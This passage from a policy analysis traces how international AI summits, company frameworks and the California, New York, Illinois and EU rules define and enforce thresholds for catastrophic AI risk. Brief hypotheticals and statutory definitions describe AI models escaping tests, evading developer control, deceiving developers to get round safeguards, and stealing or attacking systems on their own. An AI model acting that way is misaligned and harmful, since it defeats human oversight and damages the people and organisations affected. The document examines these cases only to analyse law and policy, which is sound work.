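The Critical level triggers more safeguards but does not limit what OpenAI may release once it has them. Paragraph IV allows this because it forbids a release only when safeguards cannot keep the risk below the company's threshold. If OpenAI applied its highest label to a model it wanted to sell, that would be evidence against the suspicion that companies will always judge their models to be just below their limits.

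OpenAI's April 2025 framework has capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but none for whether a model stays within what it is authorised to do. If OpenAI withheld a model because it exceeded its authorisation, the company would be doing more than its published thresholds require.

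## Whether governments produced the shared thresholds promised at Seoul

At Seoul, companies were to decide what risk they would find intolerable, and governments were to work out together where risk becomes severe. The governments' task tests the three views more directly. Optimists expect diplomats to make the terms they leave open more precise, and ministers at Seoul had written down a plan to do so. No government is known to have published a threshold proposal under that plan, and later summit texts are less specific about severe risk than the Seoul text.

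### The plan and its deadline

Press coverage in May 2024 made the plan sound firmer than it was. In the headline of *AI Seoul Summit*, Computer Weekly reported that 27 nations and the EU were "to set red lines on AI risk", though the article also noted that the statement "lacked specificity". Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, spoke of a second phase in which countries would take "concrete steps". But the ministers had planned only to develop proposals, so even complete success would have produced proposals to discuss rather than agreed thresholds.

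In the copy held by "The World and Japan" Database, the ministers gave officials a starting point by listing criteria that may help in assessing a model's risk. The criteria include the model's capabilities and limitations, how well its safeguards resist attack, foreseeable misuse, and the setting in which people use it. A risk estimate needs inputs like these, but the list is optional and includes no cut-off.

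The ministers also looked forward to the final version of the international scientific report on AI safety before the summit in France. Yoshua Bengio's team published it on 29 January 2025, twelve days before that summit opened. Many of the same governments backed the threshold proposals, which had the same deadline but never appeared. The comparison is imperfect, because summarising research is easier than agreeing on thresholds.

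The OECD's work on thresholds was the closest thing to follow-up. Its expert session in Paris produced a list of difficulties but no draft thresholds.

### The Paris statement

France's AI Action Summit had a much wider agenda than its predecessors, with safety as one subject among several. The joint statement was nearly final before leaders arrived. On 4 February 2025, the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) presented the summit as a successor to Bletchley and Seoul and proposed that member states approve the text in writing. Three days later, the Council circulated the text again, in *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), with "a minor update in the title". The fate of the threshold plan was therefore probably settled before the leaders met,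 not in last-minute bargaining in Paris.

The signatories set priorities such as wider access to AI, less market concentration, better jobs and lower energy use. The statement lists "safe" alongside other adjectives such as "ethical" and "human-centric". A short paragraph on trust and safety commends the earlier summits and notes the voluntary commitments launched there, including those companies made in Seoul. It singles out only one danger, the risk to the integrity of information. The statement has no passage on chemical or biological weapons, on models that evade human oversight, or on thresholds, which governments had planned in Seoul to develop together.

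Australia had adopted the ministerial text at Seoul. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) still described the Paris statement as building on Bletchley and Seoul. The Paris statement continued the series of meetings but did not build on their work on severe risk.

The published list of Paris signatories has 61 countries. An early count by the news agency ANI, carried by Business Standard, gave 58 countries along with the EU and the African Union. China and Brazil, both missing from the Seoul ministerial text, signed in Paris. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

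The US government did not publish objections to particular passages, but Vice President JD Vance gave its general position in a speech at the summit. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government gave almost the opposite reason. A spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the statement, but that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security.

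Britain complained that the text was vague, an awkward objection from the government that had led the threshold work. The obvious way for it to make the text clearer was to offer the proposal it had promised to help develop, but nothing on the public record shows that it did. Some observers suspected that Britain simply did not want to break with the new American administration, and both motives may have played a part.

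### What became of the word "safety"

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

After Bletchley, Matt Clifford predicted a dispute over how broadly to define "safety". Britain settled it for one institute by choosing the narrow reading and changing the word in the institute's name to match. Britain made that choice alone, outside the summits, and listed subjects to study without specifying how much risk in any of them would be too much.

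The United States followed in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In both countries, much of the work continued under the new name. The American centre kept testing models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

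India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit's declaration calls for AI that is "secure, trustworthy and robust", whereas the Bletchley signatories had wanted AI to be "safe". It favours voluntary measures led by industry, and most of it concerns access, skills and economic development. The United States and the United Kingdom returned as signatories, and China also signed. Some leading companies made new voluntary pledges at the summit on sharing data about how people use AI and on testing models in more languages, but neither pledge deals with thresholds.

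| Text | Who joined | United States, United Kingdom, China | What it specifies about severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | All three | Broad areas of concern, such as biotechnology and cybersecurity |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | United States and United Kingdom | Two dangerous kinds of capability and a plan for thresholds |
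| Paris statement, February 2025 | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union | China | No capability or threshold |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations on release | All three | No capability or threshold |

If the optimists were right, the wording should have become more exact once everyone had joined. Instead, it was most exact in Seoul, and governments then returned to general language as the number of signatories more than doubled. That pattern fits the critics' view that precise wording discourages countries from signing, but the view does not fit Paris well. The United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, refused to sign the Paris statement even though it committed signatories to very little.

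In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, many of them scientists, publicly called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. They were asking, from outside the summits, for what the ministers had already planned, which suggests they did not think governments were close to achieving it.

### The institutes' network and the scientific report

The summits did produce lasting institutions. On 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex to the leaders' declaration. Its wording is at least as loose as that of the ministers' plan. The signatories did not define "safety". They expressed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network, and said their steps "may include" sharing information about models "as appropriate" and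 exchanging evaluations "where appropriate".

Institutes from nine countries and the EU launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit. The founders included Kenya, which had not agreed the Statement of Intent, but not Germany or Italy, which had. The launch is a point in favour of open wording, since a loosely phrased ambition led to something concrete within months. It helped that several institutes already had staff and budgets, and that the ambition did not require anyone to accept a limit.

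The members then tested models together. In the first exercise, they ran similar tests on Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and more languages. Institutes learn from this work how to phrase a test in another language, for instance, or judge an ambiguous answer.

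Joint testing can establish what a given score means and whether two laboratories would arrive at the same one, but it can't show which score should stop a release. The exercises were useful groundwork for the ministers' plan because institutes would need a shared measure before they could apply a shared threshold, but the members did not go on to propose a limit. At the San Francisco meeting they had also agreed that a good risk assessment should be transparent, comprehensive and reproducible, among other things, but these standards don't specify an acceptable result.

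In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a fair description of the work the institutes had been doing.

The International AI Safety Report, as Bengio's project is now called, has done more to give governments a common vocabulary for kinds of harm. Its first full edition sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and explains its technical terms. But its mandate is to summarise evidence without recommending policies, so it doesn't define where risk becomes severe. It also lacks a single scale on which governments could set a limit, like the degrees of warming the IPCC gave them.

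### The US-China dialogue

China and the United States had been planning AI talks for months before their leaders announced a dialogue in September 2026. After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, 2026). The two sides discussed AI again during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump then lowered expectations for Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, saying that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

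The American and Chinese governments described the outcome in almost the same words but used different names for the technology. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

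| Point | White House | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Beijing's list of outcomes does not include this. When asked about it, a foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, but NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* noted that China had not confirmed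 this.

The two governments' different names for the technology recall the American "acknowledges" and the Chinese *chengren* in the texts on Taiwan, though the difference matters much less here. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so both governments seem to mean the same technology. The difference would matter only if someone took the term in its usual sense, a system far more capable than people at almost everything, because a channel for incidents with such systems would cover very little that exists today.

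"Incident" is the more important open term. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the fact sheet doesn't define it. Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, which would have roughly defined the term, but the published text has no such limit. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it equally unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in one country and shuts down a hospital there. The text doesn't settle whether that country's government must notify the other at that point or only if the agent crosses the border.

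Washington also limited how far the dialogue could go. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts in the article valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

Before the leaders met again, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out a more definite agenda for the dialogue. He said it would go forward in Shenzhen and include shared testing methods and a direct way for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* also reports the aim of keeping human judgement in control.

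Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November and discussed AI. If the exchange due that month meant the leaders' own meeting, as The Korea Times understood it in September, then it took place. It is less clear that officials held a formal session of the new dialogue. China's commerce ministry gave 13 November as the date of the first meeting of the Board of Trade that the two countries had set up, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, but no comparable date for the AI dialogue is on record.

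Accounts of what the leaders agreed are also vague. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the treasury secretary first says they agreed that people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then limits this to "major" military actions. He did not say whether a person must approve each attack or merely supervise the system. Xinhua reported, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control". In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed a narrower and clearer principle, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

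On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details on what these would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump had also told NBC that guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

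Leaders rarely admit so plainly that they left a term open, but the remark doesn't establish constructive ambiguity, because nothing suggests that Trump and Xi had conflicting definitions to hide. They may not have had definitions at all. Neither government's published wording on the dialogue mentions the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, a few days after Xi's visit, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All six companies had already joined the Seoul commitments. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

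The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and other outlets. The reported terms are firmer on outside scrutiny than the Seoul text, but they don't establish how much risk those checking a company should allow. An auditor can verify that a company follows its own rules even if those rules are lax. Unless someone adds a common limit, companies will still decide which risks are "intolerable", as they did under the Seoul text.

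### Elections as a rival explanation

Political changes may explain what happened to the threshold plan better than its wording does. The three governments with perhaps the strongest stake in the plan all changed hands or lost their leader before the proposals were due. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called a general election on 22 May 2024, the day the ministers adopted their statement, and lost power six weeks later. In South Korea, the other host, parliament impeached the president that December during a constitutional crisis. Trump replaced Biden three weeks before the Paris summit and revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day.

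Trump's return to office explains much of what followed, including Vance's speech and the renaming of the American institute. It also helps explain why nobody revived the plan. In February 2026, the United States declined to back the second edition of the scientific report, though it had supported the first.

Changes of government explain much less about the period when governments were supposed to develop the thresholds. Biden was president for 243 of the 264 days between the Seoul statement and the opening of the Paris summit, and his administration hosted the launch of the network of AI safety institutes during that time. In Britain, the incoming Labour government had promised binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models, so it had no obvious reason to drop thresholds. Another 24 countries and the EU had adopted the same statement, and none of them is known to have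 circulated a draft either.

The scientific report and the network survived the same upheavals, and each had people whose job was to deliver it. The threshold plan had no responsible body and no duty to report progress, so a new minister could let it lapse without announcing a decision, and the drafters in Paris could leave it out without explaining why. The loose wording thus contributed to the outcome, mainly by assigning the work to no one and only slightly by leaving "severe" undefined.

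It is also possible that governments did not know how to set shared thresholds. The experts at the OECD session were still struggling to translate between limits on risk and limits on capability in the week the proposals were due. But officials who had tried and failed could have published a partial draft or a list of options, as Raman and colleagues did from a university with far fewer resources than a government.

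## Definitions of catastrophic risk in European and American law

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and by July 2026 three American states had laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. In writing these laws, legislators had to define what the summits had left open. Defenders of open wording can claim some credit for these definitions if legislators built on the summit texts, but the evidence for that is mixed. One phrase from the Bletchley Declaration appears almost word for word in the AI Act, while the American definition came from a California bill that predates the Seoul summit by three months.

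### The wording of the laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first law on frontier AI safety in the United States, according to the law firm summary Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

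- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different definition. Lawmakers later replaced it with California's (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text repeats the Californian definition almost word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, and the Senate's version of that bill also repeats the definition almost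 word for word (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). In all three states, the main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train.

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" broadly, as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could significantly affect the EU market. The effect may come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code of Practice of July 2025 makes this definition more specific. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

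The Code requires signatories to write acceptance criteria for each systemic risk they identify. These are normally measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Signatories must explain why risks that meet their criteria are acceptable, allow a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
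|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Weapons assistance, unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or loss of control, in one incident | Same | Same | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, plus other risks the company identifies |
| Number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same | Same | None |
| Probability | "Foreseeable and material", with no figure | Same | Same | No figure, though a company may use risk estimates |
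| Who decides | The developer sets its own thresholds | The developer | The developer, with a yearly outside audit of compliance from 2028 | The company writes the criteria, and the European Commission can challenge its assessment |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

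For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European penalty would be $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, although one model release could involve several violations.

### A size for the disaster but no probability

The American definition specifies how severe the harm must be, but not how likely. Suppose two companies each estimate the chance that their model will help someone kill 60 people with a chemical weapon within a year. One estimates 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in a million. Sixty deaths are enough to meet the definition, but the statute sets no threshold for deciding whether either chance is "material".

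The original New York bill also set no figure for the acceptable chance of a disaster. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a narrower standard for liability. This test helps a court decide whether a developer is responsible for a disaster, but a developer can't use it to work out beforehand how much risk is allowed.

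California lets companies set their own thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", but each must describe how it defines and assesses them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), states that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A company could therefore comply even if it set a high threshold, as long as it explained how it did so.

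SB 53 also does not forbid a company to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk, although it defines that risk with a precise number. Its predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but "unreasonable" is vague.

The words "single incident" are also open to dispute. An earlier draft of SB 53 covered harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Suppose a model, acting alone, steals $10 million from each of 200 companies over a month. Under the draft, these thefts, totaling $2 billion, could easily have qualified as one scheme. Under the final text, a developer could argue that they were 200 separate incidents, each far below the threshold.

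The law is clearer about one baseline, excluding the risk from information that people can already get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore rely on the information being in a textbook or on a website, but not on its being available from a competitor's chatbot. Marginal-risk clauses in company frameworks, by contrast, compare a model with its rivals.

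The idea came from an expert group that Newsom set up after his veto. The group advised legislators to ask whether models add risk beyond what society already accepts from technologies such as search engines. The exclusion covers only information, so it provides no baseline for comparison when a model itself carries out a cyberattack.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the statute's definitions of covered models and developers, but the statute does not provide for regular review of the casualty figure in its definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new AI office and the Illinois emergency agency may use their annual reports to recommend changes to any part of their states' AI statutes.

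The Code of Practice, by contrast, contains no casualty figure, but it makes a company's decision to proceed depend on its judgement of the risk, much as paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments does. Each company still writes its own criteria for "acceptable" risk, so two signatories could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models. Unlike under the Seoul commitments, however, a public authority can demand the company's reasoning and contest it.

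### How a company's own policy becomes enforceable

Under the Seoul commitments, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked only criticism. California turns the framework into a legal duty in four steps:

1. A large developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it.
2. If it fails to comply, the state attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.
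3. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.
4. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The last step resembles the Seoul promise to explain changes publicly, but adds a deadline. A company could apparently change its framework on the day it releases a model and publish the change weeks later. The statute does not specify whether the company could rely on the unpublished version in the meantime.

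The duty to comply gives companies a reason to write vaguely, and gives a lawyer reviewing a draft framework good reason to replace "will" with "may". Suppose one company promises not to release a model until its safeguards stop outside testers in 99 of 100 attempts, and another promises "appropriate" safeguards. If each releases a model whose safeguards fail in ten of 100 attempts, the first has broken the law, while the second can argue that its safeguards were appropriate. The more careful company faces the greater legal risk because others can check its promise.

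Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. xAI and Google DeepMind both loosened their frameworks in August and September 2025, shortly before Newsom signed SB 53. The timing is consistent with the companies acting in anticipation of the law, but it doesn't establish a motive, and both also had to consider European rules.

Several provisions discourage vagueness. A framework must address ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal use of models, and a company can be penalized for publishing one that does not meet the requirements. New York is slightly stricter than California because it requires companies to describe their practices "in detail", while California requires only a description of their approach. An attorney general could argue that a framework full of "appropriate" measures does not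 meet New York's standard, though no court is known to have ruled on this.

Illinois adds a requirement for outside audits, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes has no equivalent in California or New York. Under the Senate's version of the bill, auditors may read unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied with its framework and the law's other duties. They do not have to judge whether the company's thresholds are low enough. California had planned to require audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in the final weeks and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

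The state laws settle some of what Google and the British parliamentarians argued about in 2025. A developer must publish its report before or when it deploys a model. A large developer must also include the results of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. "Deploy" means to make a model available to a third party for use, except when the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The exception might still help a company that calls a public release "experimental", although that would be hard to argue for a model open to hundreds of millions of people.

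### Whether legislators used the summit texts

The EU's AI Act is the clearest case of a law borrowing from an international declaration. Recital 110, in the preamble that explains the law's purpose, lists risks that "international approaches" have identified. The first is misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Bletchley Declaration contains the same phrase, so European legislators copied wording that negotiators had softened before that summit.

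Much of the rest of the recital closely follows the code of conduct that the G7 countries published two days before the Bletchley summit. The more specific dangers, including weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves, come from the G7 code. Bletchley therefore contributed one general phrase to the recital, which imposes no duties by itself.

The Act's duty to control these risks has earlier origins. In June 2023, nearly five months before Bletchley, the European Parliament voted to make developers of foundation models reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. The term "systemic risk" already appeared in the EU's 2022 law on large online platforms. Negotiators agreed the Act's main terms in December 2023, so the Seoul commitments came too late to shape it. Companies signed them on 21 May 2024, the day governments gave the Act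 final approval.

The Seoul summit could have influenced the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Under the Act, EU officials must take international approaches into account when codes are drafted. Raman and colleagues compare the Seoul definition of thresholds with the Code's second draft, which called on companies to specify when they would not proceed because safeguards could not keep risk below "an unacceptable level". The two closely resemble each other, but Anthropic's 2023 policy already contained a conditional promise to pause, so the drafters could have taken the idea from Seoul, from company policies, or from both.

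The summits' influence is less visible in the American laws. In its September 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the report of Newsom's expert group as the sources of SB 53. It did not mention Bletchley or the Seoul commitments. None of the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk contains the word "intolerable", the central term at Seoul.

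California's SB 1047 is the most direct predecessor. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. The bill covered weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and conduct by an autonomous model that would be a crime if a person did it. For the last two, it set a minimum of $500 million in damage. It also required developers to write safety protocols. California therefore had a draft definition with a numerical threshold before the companies promised to set their own thresholds. This counts against the claim that the open wording at Seoul made more precise definitions possible later.

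California legislators lowered the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk while they were dropping audits and reducing penalties. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the threshold as more than 100 people, but the final text sets it at 50. The committee's September list of major amendments does not explain the change. New York's original bill used 100 or more, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*.

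Companies also seem to have taken figures from legislators. The figures in xAI's framework of August 2025 are close to those in the New York bill that passed in June, and Anthropic's later compliance framework uses California's final figures. xAI is more likely to have borrowed from the bill than to have arrived at similar figures by chance, though there is no proof that it did.

Company frameworks also influenced the law. In SB 53's findings, California's legislators wrote that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all reported enough. New York's findings contain nearly the same sentence. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told the committee that the bill would formalise practices many frontier companies already followed. It named its own policy and those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and warned that without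 a law, competition could lead companies to weaken their programmes.

The Seoul summit therefore played an indirect role. Most of the companies with frameworks published them after the summit, which made it easier for legislators to treat them as normal practice. But a bill based only on the three policies that preceded the summit would probably have looked much the same. Perhaps the summit's greatest effect was to reduce political resistance, because companies could hardly object to publishing documents they had already promised to publish. Trade groups still objected to parts of SB 53, including its penalties and terms in its whistleblower rules that they called "inherently subjective".

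The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, is a second indirect link. The Californian committee repeatedly used it to explain the risks of frontier models and the difficulty of acting on limited evidence. As the summits' organisers had hoped, the report gave legislators a shared account of the dangers, but it did not include a casualty figure.

Later states had less need of an international source. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that Hochul and New York's legislative leaders used California's law as their framework, and Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, writes that Illinois largely modelled its law on the other two. The three states' shared definition is therefore closer to one decision copied twice than to three independent judgements. Copying still led the states to agree on a number, which governments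 did not manage through the summits.

Legislators chose the casualty figure without a reliable way to calculate the chance of an AI disaster, which is also evidence against the view that nobody knew how to define intolerable risk. A lack of knowledge more easily explains the missing probability.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Only California and the EU could enforce their rules in 2026. Most of the Illinois law and all of the amended RAISE Act take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will not require frameworks or audits until 2028.

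In Europe, the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Meta declined to sign the Code of Practice, so it must show that it complies with the Act in another way. The Commission is not known to have fined any company in the first four months of these powers, but that is too short a period to show how strictly it will interpret "acceptable".

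No penalty under SB 53 is known either, but one public dispute shows how vague wording can serve as a defence. In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as high-risk for cybersecurity. According to Fortune, the group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

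OpenAI's reading of its own text would have been difficult to challenge under the Seoul commitments. Under SB 53, the attorney general could ask a court to reject that reading, but no one else can sue for the law's penalties.

The absence of known penalties is weak evidence that companies are complying. Reports of serious incidents are confidential, and the state's emergency office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Suppose a model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers, causing $10 million in damage but no injuries. The developer would have to report this only if the model had deceived the developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer would be the first to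 judge whether the risk was materially greater.
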